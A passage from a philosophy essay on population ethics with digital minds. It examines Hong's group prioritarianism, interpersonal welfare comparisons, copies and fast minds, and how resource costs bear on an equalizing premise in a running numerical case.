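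### Extra weight for the best-off

Theodore Sider's geometrism gives the most weight to the best-off individuals. It ranks everyone with a life worth living from best-off to worst-off and multiplies each one's welfare by a weight that shrinks by a constant factor with each place. If the factor is one half, two people with welfare of 14 and 4 have a combined value of 14 + 2 = 16, while two people at 10 have a value of 10 + 5 = 15. The unequal pair ranks higher even though its total welfare is lower, at 18 rather than 20.

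In a list as long as A+, even very slowly shrinking weights leave the digital minds with almost no influence. If each weight is smaller than the one before by more than about one part in 116 billion, A+ ranks above B. Parfit's complaint about the Elitist View applies to this formula, which would also favour a digital elite over a human majority.

### Group prioritarianism

In *Group prioritarianism*, the philosopher Frank Hong (2024) looks for a theory that would protect humanity while valuing only welfare. He starts from a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement. It implies that replacing a happy human with ten digital minds, each with 100 times that human's welfare, always makes a population better, even if the replacements continue until no humans are left.

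The total view, the average view and most critical-level views imply this principle. Prioritarianism does too, because a new mind with a superb life adds more value than a human life does, even after the discount for being well off. Hong adds that ignoring welfare above the best human level would not help, since ten minds at that level would still count for more than one human.

His proposal is to apply the diminishing weight to the welfare of groups. If *W*<sub>h</sub> is the total welfare of humans and *W*<sub>d</sub> the total welfare of digital minds, the value of an outcome is

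*g*(*W*<sub>h</sub>) + *g*(*W*<sub>d</sub>),

where *g* always rises but less and less steeply. A further unit of welfare therefore counts for more in the group that has less in total. Hong's own formula also includes the share of resources that each group receives, and the efficiency with which the group turns them into welfare.

He motivates the theory with three cases. In the first, two equally qualified applicants are equally well off as individuals, but only one belongs to a historically marginalized group, and it may seem better to give that person the job. In the second, land could be used for a nature reserve, which would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare each a year, or for a shopping mall, which would give 1,000 humans 1 extra unit each. Many people would choose the reserve, although the mall produces twice as much welfare. In the third, two groups are equally well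 off today, but one used to oppress the other, and it may seem better to transfer some welfare to the formerly oppressed group.

People usually respond to such cases by saying that diversity, biodiversity or justice has value of its own. Hong thinks that fairness between groups can explain all these cases, but his explanation of the last one is incomplete. If bad weather rather than oppression had made one group worse off in the past, his formula would give it the same priority, while most people would see less reason for a transfer.

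In Hong's example, digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit of resources as humans do. If *g* is the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1 per cent of all resources. If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, the square root would give humans 0.01 per cent, the share that Shulman and Bostrom proposed. If *g* is the logarithm, humans and digital minds get half each. The square root protects humans fairly weakly. If the resources could support 10 billion humans, a 0.1 per cent share would support about 10 million, and digital minds would replace the rest.

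Hong calls his theory welfarist because only welfare has value in it, but it also matters whose welfare it is. If the 10 billion humans in A+ changed places with 10 billion of the digital minds, the welfare levels in the population would stay the same. With *g* as the square root and totals in billions, however, the population's value would fall from 58.3 to 50. Group prioritarianism therefore violates anonymity, which every ranking in the earlier comparison of welfarist theories satisfied.

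### Equal individuals, unequal groups

Hong's theory conflicts with the equalizing premise in the running case, at least if *g* is the square root. The illustrative figures below and the application to the premise are not Hong's.

| Outcome | Human total (billions) | Digital total (billions) | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 800 | 900 | 58.3 |
| Everyone at 17 | 170 | 1,530 | 52.2 |
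| B | 200 | 1,800 | 56.6 |
| U (humans at 1, digital minds at 23) | 10 | 2,070 | 48.7 |

Each human in A+ has eight times as much welfare as each digital mind, but the two groups' totals are nearly equal, at 800 for the humans and 900 for the digital minds. The theory therefore treats the humans in A+ as the slightly worse-off group. Moving to B makes individuals equal but leaves the digital group with nine times as much welfare as the human group. The earlier derivation of the premise includes an equal-division step that puts everyone at 17. The theory rejects that step, but it accepts the Pareto step and ranks B above U.

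The conflict arises only because the groups differ in size. When two groups are equally large, giving every individual the same welfare also gives both groups the same total, so the theory agrees with the premise about Parfit's original case. When the groups are unequal in size, any *g* that rises less and less steeply will conflict with the premise in some cases. On the square-root version, one more unit for a human in B, where every individual has a welfare of 20, counts as much as about three units for a digital mind. Taking two units from digital minds to give one to a human would therefore count as an improvement, even though it would lower total welfare and create inequality.

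Hong accepts something close to this. He grants that a small benefit to a better-off individual can sometimes matter more than a large benefit to a worse-off one, if the better-off individual belongs to a much more disadvantaged group. He thinks we have to accept this to prevent human needs from being crowded out by huge numbers of digital minds whose welfare is just below the human average.

How well the theory prevents this depends on *g*. The table shows the level above which an equal outcome is better than A+, for different numbers of digital minds per human.

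| Digital minds per human | Total welfare | Group totals, square root | Group totals, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 36.6 | 28.3 |
| 9 | 17 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| 99 | 10.7 | 13.6 | 28.3 |
| 999 | 10.07 | 11.2 | 28.3 |

With the square root, humans are less protected as the digital population grows, and B ranks above A+ once there are 12 digital minds to each human. With the logarithm, the limit on how far the humans' level can fall is the same however many digital minds there are, but it would still allow a fall from 80 to 29. When there is one digital mind to each human, humans must give up more under both versions than under the total view, because the digital minds are clearly the worse-off group.

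### Adding up welfare within a group

The theory also needs a way to combine the welfare of a group's members. Hong mostly uses the sum. Using a priority-weighted sum instead reverses the verdict in the running case, although Hong writes in a footnote that one could use either and that the choice makes little difference.

| Welfare of a group | Value of A+ | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| sum of its members' welfare | 58.3 | 56.6 |
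| sum of the square roots of its members' welfare | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| average of its members' welfare | 12.1 | 8.9 |

In each row, the value of an outcome is the square root of the human figure plus the square root of the digital figure. Giving priority to worse-off individuals within each group helps the digital minds just enough to put B ahead. Hong had leaned towards this method in a draft he posted under his initials, *Group Prioritarianism* (FSH 2023). He thought a group's welfare should probably also be a prioritarian sum, because the reasons for the theory come from ordinary prioritarianism.

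It also matters whether a group includes its past members. Hong considers an objection modelled on Parfit's objection to the average view. Suppose you can give a chocolate bar to one of two equally well-off people, only one of whom is Egyptian. If the ancient Egyptians had a golden age, the theory may favour the person who isn't Egyptian, so you'd have to study Egyptology to decide. Hong replies that benefiting either person still makes the world better, and that a theory should take account of history if it is to support reparations.

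But counting past welfare may also weaken humans' claim to the next unit of welfare, because it makes them a better-off group. More than 100 billion humans have probably lived so far, and their welfare would belong to the human total in both A+ and B. With the square root and simple sums, B becomes better than A+ once past humans have a combined welfare of about 122 billion, which is an average of less than 2 each. With the logarithm, their combined welfare must reach 400 billion.

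### Which groups count

If everyone belonged to a single group, Hong's theory would reduce to total utilitarianism or whatever other method we use within groups. If every individual were a separate group, it would reduce to ordinary prioritarianism. B would rank above A+ in both cases. A+ ranks above B only because we treat humans and digital minds as two groups.

Dividing the digital minds into groups can make B rank above A+ again, as the premise requires. Suppose they form two equally large groups, perhaps because they descend from two very different designs. With square roots and simple sums, A+ then has a value of 70.7 and B a value of 74.1. Dividing the humans into two groups as well puts A+ ahead, at 82.4 against 80.0. In general, with equal subgroups, A+ stays ahead only if there are fewer than about 1.3 digital groups to each human group. With the logarithm, two digital groups to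 one human group produce an exact tie.

Hong recognizes that not every group is morally relevant. As a rough guide, he suggests that the relevant groups have features that help explain very large differences in welfare, as race and gender do in some societies. He argues that the difference between humans and highly efficient digital minds passes this test. He does not treat the test as a necessary condition, so the two groups could still count in B even if they fail it there because everyone has the same welfare. He thinks that humans surrounded by a large population of AIs with only human-level welfare would still be a distinct minority with a claim to special priority, much as Cantonese speakers are in China.

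Hong does not offer a full theory of which groups matter, and argues that we should settle the question partly by asking which transfers seem to make things better. He compares this to the philosopher David Lewis's account of statements about what would have happened. Lewis explained these statements using similarity between possible worlds, but we judge which worlds are relevantly similar partly by asking which of the statements are true. Likewise, Hong says, we can see that people with exactly Bob's level of welfare are not a relevant group, because moving welfare to people just because they belong to that group is obviously no improvement. In the draft, FSH doubted that anyone would find a good theory of groups, since for any set of principles one could construct a group that satisfies them and doesn't matter.

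This method may be a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it weakens the theory as a reply to the equalizing premise. Someone who already thinks that B is better than A+ can take that judgement as evidence that humans and digital minds are not groups of the relevant kind. The theory therefore gives supporters of levelling little reason to change their view, although it does give opponents a consistent position.

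### New groups and old ones

If we could compare populations with different groups, simply forming a new group would raise the value of an outcome. A single group with 1,000 units of welfare has a square-root value of 31.6, while two groups with 500 each have a combined value of 44.7. A society could then improve the world by slightly oppressing its bald people until they became a separate group. Hong finds this ridiculous and avoids it with his Strong Group-Affecting Principle, which says that populations containing different groups are incomparable. His view resembles the person-affecting slogan that we should make people happy but be neutral about making happy people, with groups in place of people.

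He admits that the principle has its own odd result, because creating a group through oppression would not make the world worse either. He also considers a weaker version, in which the effects on existing groups are only one consideration among several. He prefers the strong version because, under the weaker one, the enormous welfare of digital minds might still outweigh the loss of humanity.

In the mere addition argument, the strong principle makes A and A+ incomparable because A contains no digital minds. It does not affect the comparison of A+ and B, which contain the same two groups. It also does not prevent further additions once digital minds exist. On the square-root version with simple sums, adding 900 billion more digital minds at level 1 to B is an improvement. Levelling that larger population so that everyone is at 3 makes it worse, but its value is then 60.0, still higher than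 the 58.3 of A+. On this version, therefore, the outcome is worse than A+ when the humans fall from 80 to 20, but better when they fall to 3 and enough digital minds are added. With the logarithm, the population at 3 ranks below A+.

Someone could also try to get around Hong's theory by replacing each human with ten digital minds that form a new group. The strong principle implies that this would make the world neither better nor worse. Hong replies that the case hardly matters, because we could make every new mind part of a different group only by treating each group completely differently in society. This is a fair reply to an extreme case, but a few very different kinds of digital minds seem quite possible, and two digital groups are enough to reverse the square-root ranking of A+ and B.

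### Privileged minorities

The calculation that supports keeping 10 billion humans at a welfare level of 80 would also support keeping a small human elite at that level. Suppose that a racial minority of 10 million people rules a country and lives at 80, while the other 90 million live at 10. Alternatively, all 100 million could live at 20. These numbers have the same proportions as the running case, so the square-root version with simple sums ranks the unequal society higher. Hong cannot easily reply that the minority is not a relevant group, because race explains the difference in welfare here, and his rough guide to relevance is whether group membership explains such a difference.

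Hong discusses a related case, "Neglect the masses", in which a handful of extremely well-off royals live alongside an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the welfare of everyone in the larger group or create one more royal with an okay life. If *g* flattens out quickly enough and the larger group is big enough, the theory implies that creating the extra royal is better. Hong's sample functions, the square root and the logarithm, don't have this implication, because doubling the larger group's welfare always counts for more under either one. The levelling case is the more serious problem because it arises with both functions.

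One of his replies is to measure a group's welfare by Thomas Hurka's variable value view, which, like Ng's Theory X′, comes close to average utilitarianism in large populations. This helps the masses against the extra royal, because doubling their average matters a lot and a new royal with an okay life lowers the royal average. But it doesn't help the 90 million people in the levelling case. With averages, the unequal society has a value of 12.1 and the equal one 8.9, a larger margin than before, because the formula compares one group's average loss of 60 with another group's average gain of 10, regardless of each group's size.

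His other reply is to accept that small groups may keep some advantage over large ones. Humans could count as the privileged few relative to insects and as the masses relative to extremely happy digital minds. Always favoring the claims of the worst-off might leave everything to insects, while always favoring those of the best-off might leave everything to digital minds. Hong presents his theory as a reasonable middle ground and says that some unintuitive results are worth accepting for human survival.

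Human survival is not at stake in the running case, however, since all 10 billion humans are alive in B with lives worth living. The theory would also leave humans worse off than digital minds if the groups were reversed. The same square-root formula would rank an outcome with 10 billion digital minds at 80 and 90 billion humans at 10 above one with everyone at 20.

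## Comparing welfare between humans and digital minds

The equalizing premise and every ranking so far, including Hong's, depend on a human's 80 and a digital mind's 10 being on the same scale. Whether B is equal and has a higher total than A+ depends on how we measure welfare and length of life, and on how many minds we count.

### Why the comparison is hard

People compare one another's welfare all the time, and this works reasonably well because human brains, bodies and histories are similar. If one patient rates his pain at 9 and another rates hers at 2, a doctor has some reason to treat the first patient first. But the method is rough even among humans. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* treats as an open problem how to turn people's reports about their own lives into numbers that we can compare between individuals.

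A digital mind may share neither anatomy nor ancestry with humans, so the same amount of information processing might not come with the same amount of pleasure in it as in a human brain. Unlike a mouse, it might be able to tell us how it feels, but if it learned to talk from human writing, it might describe its pains in human terms even if they were unlike ours.

If welfare consists in getting what one prefers, comparing it between minds is also difficult in principle. Economists usually measure the strength of preferences by asking which gambles someone would accept. Suppose a digital mind is indifferent between a day's work and an even chance of a day's music or a day's idleness. Work then lies halfway between the other two on its preference scale. Multiplying every value on that scale by ten would leave all such choices unchanged, so the mind's choices can't show whether its welfare level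 is 10 or 100. As Shulman and Bostrom put it, the strength of a preference is defined only in relation to the same agent's other preferences. Hausman (1995) used this kind of difficulty to argue against the preference theory of welfare in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Hedonists are better placed in theory, since pleasures may have real intensities, but nobody can directly observe the intensity of another mind's pleasure.

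### Giving every mind the same range

One way to compare welfare between humans and digital minds is to normalize, by assigning one number to every mind's best possible state and another to every mind's worst. Some people think this is correct. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for Arb Research, doubts that the greatest possible pleasure differs in intensity between conscious individuals. Rethink Priorities' *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* argues that several prominent theories of what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant could support a similar equality between humans and chickens.

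Normalizing could change whether the premise applies to the running case. Suppose that, on the scale used so far, the best possible human life is at 100 and the best possible life for one of the digital minds is at 25. Normalizing multiplies the digital minds' scores by four, which puts them at 40 in A+ and 80 in B, while the humans still fall from 80 to 20. The premise then does not apply, because the move to B no longer equalizes welfare but puts the humans at the bottom instead of the digital minds.

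Shulman and Bostrom object that normalizing preferences gives a minimal system, such as a digital thermostat, as much weight as a psychologically complex mind. It also ignores the emotional signs we use to judge how badly people want something. A commenter on the Arb Research piece noted that one mind's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as its greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times. If we match their greatest pleasures, their worst sufferings differ by a factor of two, and vice versa. Matching both puts the neutral point in a different place for each mind. The author agreed that this probably defeats the simple version of the proposal.

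### Near-identical minds

The case that welfare can be compared between minds is strongest for two identical brains. If someone's headache today is worse than yesterday's, it is hard to deny that it would also be worse than a headache exactly like yesterday's in an exact duplicate of that person. A digital mind could come close to being such a duplicate if it were an emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular human brain.

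An emulation's welfare is on the human scale only if it has the same experiences as the brain it copies. Under Shulman and Bostrom's principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have equal moral status, whatever they are made of. As the commentary points out, someone who thinks that only biological neurons can be conscious could accept this principle and still deny that emulations have interests. The running case already assumes that digital minds have welfare, and if an emulation does, there is little reason to expect its pains to be ten times stronger or weaker than the original's. But the same brain might feel different pains in a different body, or without a body.

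The comments on the Arb Research piece also suggest working outwards from identical brains through a chain of small changes. Suppose two brains differ only in that the second has lost some of its pain-producing neurons. The same injury probably causes less pain in the second. If every change between one mind and another lowers the pain, we can rank the two pains, and if we know how much each change lowers it, we can say how much they differ. If some changes raise the pain and others lower it, and we don't know by how much, the method may give no answer. *Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons* therefore defends a middle position, in which comparisons have tight bounds when two beings realize their welfare in similar ways, and wide bounds or none when they do so very differently.

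### How exact the comparison has to be

Let one unit on the digital scale be worth *k* human units. Each digital mind then has a welfare of 10*k* human units in A+ and 20*k* in B. Total welfare, in billions of human units, is 800 + 900*k* in A+ and 200 + 1,800*k* in B, so B has the higher total if *k* is above two-thirds. But B is perfectly equal only if *k* is exactly 1, which no vague comparison could establish. This might seem to imply that the premise never applies across different kinds of mind.

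That does not follow. If *k* is 1.2, humans are at 20 in B and digital minds are at 24. A third outcome with everyone at 19 has a total of 1,900 billion, against 1,880 billion in A+, so it is better than A+ under the premise. Everyone in B is above 19, so B is better than the third outcome by the Pareto principle. By transitivity, B is better than A+, even though welfare in B is not quite equal. The same argument works for any *k* between about 0.73 and 1.33.

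| Human units per digital unit (*k*) | Human and digital levels in A+ | Human and digital levels in B | Total in A+ (billions) | Total in B (billions) | Does the argument rank B above A+? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 and 5 | 20 and 10 | 1,250 | 1,100 | no |
| 0.8 | 80 and 8 | 20 and 16 | 1,520 | 1,640 | yes |
| 1.2 | 80 and 12 | 20 and 24 | 1,880 | 2,360 | yes |
| 2 | 80 and 20 | 20 and 40 | 2,600 | 3,800 | no |
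| 4 | 80 and 40 | 20 and 80 | 4,400 | 7,400 | no |

If all the reasonable exchange rates lie between, say, 0.8 and 1.25, B is better at every one of them, so we don't need to know which rate is right. A range this narrow may be a fair hope for emulations, but it seems optimistic for minds with a very different architecture.

Huemer's wording requires only a more equal distribution, so it allows for more error in *k*. If Lorenz dominance is the test of equality, it ranks B above A+ for any *k* between about 0.67 and 1.49. With the Gini coefficient, the upper limit rises to about 4.2, so the range includes the rate of 4 that normalizing gave. At that rate, the Gini version ranks B above A+ even though the worst-off are at 40 in A+ and at 20 in B, which is another reason not to rely on it.

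Outside these ranges, the premise can still favour some other outcome over A+. For example, if *k* is 0.5, putting humans at 15 and digital minds at 30 on the digital minds' scale makes everyone equal and raises the total from 1,250 billion to 1,500 billion. A mistake about the exchange rate therefore doesn't undermine the premise, but it leads us to pick the wrong outcome as the equal one.

The zero point, which is hard to locate even for humans, matters less here than it does for the addition step. *Mind and Value* notes that most people place themselves below the midpoint of one widely used survey scale, but that the midpoint is probably well above the level at which people think a life stops being worth living. If we have put every digital life 20 units too high, the digital minds are really at −10 in A+ and at 0 in B. Creating them was then a mistake on most views, but B is still better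 than A+, by the same reasoning as before, with everyone at −0.5 in the third outcome.

Someone who believes there is a true exchange rate but is unsure what it is might average over the possibilities. The result can depend on the unit used. Suppose that *k* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. In human units, a digital unit is worth 5.05 on average, so the digital minds' expected gain (4,545 billion) far exceeds the humans' loss (600 billion). In digital units, a human unit is worth 5.05 on average, so the humans' expected loss (3,030 billion) far exceeds the digital minds' gain (900 billion). This is a form of the two envelopes problem. Expected values cannot settle whether the gain outweighs the loss unless there is a reason to hold one of the two units fixed.

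### Welfare relative to capacity

A dog can have a low level of welfare and still be doing very well for a dog. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), Jeff McMahan used this example to distinguish well-being from what he called fortune, which depends on how a being's well-being compares with some appropriate standard. Vallentyne proposed that egalitarians equalize something similar, well-being relative to cognitive capacities, to avoid the transfers to mice.

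Suppose the capacities are again 100 for humans and 25 for digital minds, but this time the difference is real. The greatest joys possible for the digital minds are then only a quarter as good as the humans'. Each being's fortune is its welfare divided by its capacity.

| Outcome | Fortune of each human | Fortune of each digital mind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.74 |

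Average fortune is higher in B, but the gap between the two groups has grown from 0.4 to 0.6, and humans are now the worse-off group. B is not equal on this measure, so the premise does not apply.

Restating the premise in terms of fortune protects humans less than this suggests. The restated premise implies that any outcome in which everyone has an equal fortune above 0.44 is better than A+. At a fortune of 0.45, humans would have a welfare of 45 and digital minds 11.25. Each human would lose 35 units of welfare so that each digital mind could gain 1.25, and total welfare would fall from 1,700 billion to about 1,460 billion. Suppose instead that designers gave the digital minds a capacity of 1,000, with pleasures far beyond the human range. A welfare of 10 would then be a fortune of only 0.01, and an equal fortune of 0.09 would put humans at 9 and digital minds at 90.

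It is also unclear which standard to use for judging whether a being is fortunate. McMahan considers comparing it with what is normal for its species, but rejects this because if genetically enhanced chimpanzees bred until they were the majority, ordinary chimpanzees would fall below the norm and count as unfortunate, though nothing had happened to them. A popular new release of a digital mind would have the same effect on every older mind overnight.

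McMahan prefers, with reservations, to compare a being's welfare with the welfare possible with the highest capacities it ever had or had the native potential to develop. If a stroke reduces a person with Bertrand Russell's mind to the contentment of a dog, that person is terribly unfortunate, though a dog is not. On this standard, a company could not improve its digital workers' fortune by reducing their capacities while they were running. But McMahan admits that he cannot say what separates native potential from outside enhancement. Giving a brain a chemical it lacks seems to awaken a potential, while grafting on new tissue seems to add one, and there are many cases in between. If the digital minds in the running case count as having the potential for a capacity of 100, their fortune is 0.1 in A+ and 0.2 in B, where humans are also at 0.2. Average fortune then rises from 0.17 in A+ to 0.2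 in B, so the premise applies after all.

A low capacity may itself be the misfortune, and this objection is especially strong when someone chose the capacity. Suppose that before any digital minds exist, an engineer changes their design so that their capacity is 12.5 instead of 25, but their welfare is still 10. Everyone in A+ now has a fortune of 0.8. The engineer has made humans and digital minds equal without improving anyone's life, by ensuring that the digital minds could never have done much better.

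McMahan would resist the thought behind this objection. He thinks it is no misfortune to be a lower kind of being, just as humans are not unfortunate because they are not gods. He also argues that someone whose life is worth living, and who would otherwise never have existed, can hardly complain of having been created with limited capacities. He may be right about complaints, but the engineer could have created more capable minds with better lives. A measure on which the worse design makes the outcome more equal seems to fail to capture what was objectionable about A+.

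McMahan's argument does not support replacing welfare with fortune in the equalizing premise. He applies fortune to principles that help people who are badly off by an absolute standard, such as a guaranteed decent minimum. For principles that compare people with one another, he grants that those born with severe cognitive disabilities are disadvantaged, because their welfare is lower, even if they are not unfortunate. He excludes them from these principles on the separate and very controversial ground that they lack the psychological capacities needed to fall within the scope of justice. Digital minds that reason as well as humans would presumably have those capacities. He also sets telic egalitarianism aside. So anyone who wants to use fortune to avoid the move to B needs Vallentyne's proposal.

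Shulman and Bostrom report that Kagan would instead weight interests by moral status. Total welfare weighted in this way would be lower in B if a unit of digital welfare counted for less than two-thirds of a unit of human welfare. This is the same threshold as for the exchange rate, but here a digital mind at 20 is exactly as well off as a human at 20. The premise therefore does apply, and someone who ranks A+ above B because of status has to reject the premise.

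### Copies and shared experiences

The move from A+ to B raises total welfare only if there are more than six digital minds per human, or more than 60 billion in all. If all 90 billion are copies of a few originals, they may not count as more than 60 billion minds. Shulman and Bostrom mention in a footnote that an exact copy might be a new person or just another instance of the person it was copied from.

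Suppose the 90 billion running minds consist of one billion sets of 90 identical copies, and the copies in each set receive the same inputs and go through the same states. There are at least three ways to count them.

| How we count the copies | Digital subjects | Level of each in A+ and B | Total in A+ (billions) | Total in B (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each copy is a subject | 90 billion | 10 and 20 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
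| each set is one subject, and duplicates add nothing | 1 billion | 10 and 20 | 810 | 220 |
| each set is one subject, and its copies' welfare adds up | 1 billion | 900 and 1,800 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

The premise applies only on the first way of counting. On the second, welfare is equal in B, but the total is much lower than in A+. On the third, the total rises, but each digital subject is already far better off than any human in A+, and B increases that inequality.

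The second way has some appeal when the copying is trivial. Engineers sometimes run the same program on two processors in case one fails, and it would be odd if switching on the backup doubled the amount of welfare. But the copies are physically separate, and stopping one that was in pain would do nothing for the other 89. If duplicates added nothing, there would also be no point in relieving some of them without relieving all of them.

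The dispute matters much less once the copies diverge. Most people who copy a digital worker will want the copies to do different things, and after a week of different work they will have different experiences and memories. They might still be one person in some sense, as under the third way of counting. But a miserable copy gets no benefit from the happiness of another copy it has never met, so there is a strong case for treating each as a separate subject when we ask who is worse off.

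Minds could also overlap. If engineers connected two digital minds so that a single pain belonged to both, we could count two subjects in pain or one painful experience. *Mind and Value* lists this choice among its open questions. Suppose the digital minds form one billion networks of 90 members, and some fraction *p* of each member's 10-unit gain comes from experiences that the whole network shares. If we count each shared experience once, the digital minds gain (900 − 890*p*) billion units. This exceeds the humans' loss of 600 billion only if *p* is less than about a third.

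A defender of the digital minds can reply that how good or bad an experience is usually depends on the rest of the mind that has it. Two connected minds might share a sensation that frightens one and merely interests the other. They would not share the fear or the interest, which may account for most of the welfare at stake. Counting experiences would then give nearly the same total as counting subjects if the minds overlap only slightly, but not if they overlap almost completely. In that case, it is also doubtful that there are 90 minds.

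### Lifetimes, moments and fast minds

A welfare level here describes a whole life, and digital lives could differ greatly from human ones in length and speed. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware, but a much smaller difference is enough to change the running case. Suppose each human lives for 80 years and gets one unit of welfare a year. Each digital mind runs 120 times as fast as a human and also gets one unit per subjective year. Its owner deletes it after one calendar month, when it has lived ten subjective years.

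| Measure of welfare | Each human in A+ | Each digital mind in A+ |
|---|---|---|
| whole life, in subjective time | 80 | 10 |
| whole life, in calendar time | 80 | 0.08 |
| per subjective year | 1 | 1 |
| per calendar year | 1 | 120 |

Only the first row gives the figures for the running case. If we count a life's welfare by calendar time, a digital mind that lives twice as long in B gains only another 0.08. Total welfare falls from about 808 billion to 215 billion, and the premise does not apply. At this rate, any speed above one and a half times human speed is enough to reverse the change in the total.

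Shulman and Bostrom think that subjective time is the right measure of how much welfare a longer life brings. A good argument for this is that if calendar time counted instead, running the same life on a slower chip would make it better, although its subject would notice no difference. But subjective time is not just processing speed, since a mind might carry out twice as many operations a second without feeling that any more time had passed. Rethink Priorities treats temporal perception as something researchers can plausibly measure and compare across animal species, but the clock speed of a digital mind's hardware would at best be indirect evidence of how that mind experiences time.

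The last two rows of the table matter to anyone who thinks that inequality is bad between people at particular times, rather than between whole lives. In welfare per subjective year, the two groups in A+ are already equal. They would remain equal if B came about because humans died at 20, but would become unequal if it came about because humans lived to 80 with a quarter of the welfare each year. In welfare per calendar year, the digital minds are already better off in A+.

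The ratio of digital minds to humans also changes. If 90 billion one-month digital lives are spread evenly over 80 years, only about 94 million digital minds exist at any one time, alongside 10 billion humans. Humans therefore always outnumber digital minds by more than a hundred to one, even though there are nine digital lives for each human life.

Whole lives seem a better basis for comparison here than single moments. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that early deletion might be a large deprivation for a mind that could have run for a very long time, or very unfair when others live out long lives. Comparing moments would miss both problems, because each moment of the deleted mind's life may have been as good as anyone's.

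In this example, the obvious way to raise a digital mind's welfare from 10 to 20 is to let it run for a second month. On a fixed amount of hardware, however, doubling the length of every digital life would halve the number of lives, from 90 billion to 45 billion. The premise would then not apply, because the population would no longer be the same. Reaching B with all 90 billion digital minds would require twice as much computing time.

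## Equal welfare and the transfer of resources

A government can transfer resources between beings, but not welfare itself. The same resources may do much more for a digital mind than for a human, or much less. Doubling a digital mind's computing time takes more hardware and electricity, and someone has to go without what those resources could otherwise have provided.

### Three ways to divide the same resources

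Suppose, for illustration, that a human needs 10 units of resources for each unit of welfare and a digital mind needs 1, however well off they already are. In A+, each human then uses 800 units of resources and each digital mind uses 10, for a total of 8,900 billion units. A planner could divide the same resources in other ways.

| Division | Resources per human | Resources per digital mind | Human welfare | Digital welfare | Total welfare (billions) |
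|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 800 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 1,700 |
| Equal welfare | 468 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 4,684 |
| Equal resources | 89 | 89 | 8.9 | 89 | 8,099 |
| Highest total | 0 | 98.9 | 0 | 98.9 | 8,900 |

Under the equalizing premise, equal welfare is better than A+ because its total welfare is higher. When welfare is equal, each human still has ten times the resources of a digital mind. Dividing resources equally would leave humans with a tenth of the digital minds' welfare, and maximizing total welfare would leave humans with no resources. In practice they would die, which is represented in the model as a welfare of 0.

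The premise does not support moving from equal welfare to equal resources or to the highest total welfare, because both have more welfare but distribute it unequally.

### When equalizing raises the total

The total rises in this example because humans are both better off and costlier. To see why this is enough, let *n* humans be at level *h* and *m* digital minds at a lower level *l*, and let a unit of welfare cost *c*<sub>h</sub> for a human and *c*<sub>d</sub> for a digital mind. The planner brings everyone to level *e* without wasting anything. The resources that humans give up must equal those that digital minds receive:

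*n* *c*<sub>h</sub> (*h* − *e*) = *m* *c*<sub>d</sub> (*e* − *l*).

The humans' combined loss of welfare is *n*(*h* − *e*), and the digital minds' combined gain is *m*(*e* − *l*). Rearranging the equation gives

gain / loss = *c*<sub>h</sub> / *c*<sub>d</sub>.

The gain therefore exceeds the loss exactly when a unit of welfare requires more resources for a human than for a digital mind. In the example, humans lose 332 billion units and digital minds gain ten times as much. The proof does not depend on which group is human, so if the resources required per unit are constant, equalizing raises total welfare exactly when the better-off group requires more resources per unit. With more than two groups, the total rises exactly when welfare and the resources required per unit are positively correlated across individuals.

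If the resource requirements are reversed, so that a unit of welfare takes 1 unit of resources for a human and 10 for a digital mind, A+ uses 9,800 billion units of resources. Dividing these to equalize welfare gives everyone a welfare of 10.8. Each human loses 69 units of welfare, while each digital mind gains less than 1. Total welfare falls from 1,700 billion to 1,077 billion, so the premise does not rank the two outcomes. Under leximin, the change would still be an improvement.

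Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons to expect that humans will cost more to support than digital minds. Computer hardware will probably become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body, virtual goods tend to cost less than housing and transport, and digital minds need not suffer from bad weather, pollution or ageing. They imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. The Arb Research commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that Shulman and Bostrom offer little argument, and cite no source, for the claim that digital minds will be cheap to sustain. The first digital minds might well be expensive to run, in which case the scenario with the costs reversed would describe them better.

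The number of digital minds doesn't affect whether equalizing raises the total, but it does affect how far human welfare falls. At a cost ratio of 10 to 1, with 999 digital minds to each human, everyone ends at 10.7. Humans lose less when digital minds use resources more efficiently, because a small cut in human welfare then frees enough resources to lift all the digital minds. With nine digital minds to each human, everyone ends at 75.1 if the cost ratio is 120 to 1, and at 79.4 if it is 1,000 to 1. Maximizing the total would leave humans at 0 in all these cases.

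### Diminishing returns and losses in transfer

Humans usually gain less welfare from each extra unit of resources as they become richer, so it is unrealistic to assume that each unit of welfare always takes the same amount of resources. Sen (1979) explains in *Equality of What?* how this affects the utilitarian division of a cake. Total welfare is highest when everyone would gain the same amount from the next crumb. If everyone benefits from cake in the same way, this division also gives everyone equal welfare, which Sen calls "egalitarianism by serendipity". If people benefit differently, maximizing total welfare and equalizing it require different divisions.

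How much they differ depends on whose welfare has diminishing returns to resources. The table compares constant returns with square-root returns, where doubling someone's welfare takes four times the resources. The scales are chosen so that A+ is the same in every row.

| Returns to resources | Equal welfare: everyone at | Equal resources: humans, digital minds | Highest total: humans, digital minds |
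|---|---|---|---|
| constant for both | 46.8 | 8.9, 89 | 0, 98.9 |
| diminishing for humans only | 55.7 | 26.7, 89 | 4.0, 98.7 |
| diminishing for both | 29.5 | 26.7, 29.8 | 24.1, 30.1 |

When returns diminish for both groups, the three divisions are nearly the same. Humans in A+ need so many resources mainly because they are already so well off. At the same level of welfare, a human would need only 1.25 times as much as a digital mind. When returns diminish only for humans, maximizing total welfare is almost as bad for them as before.

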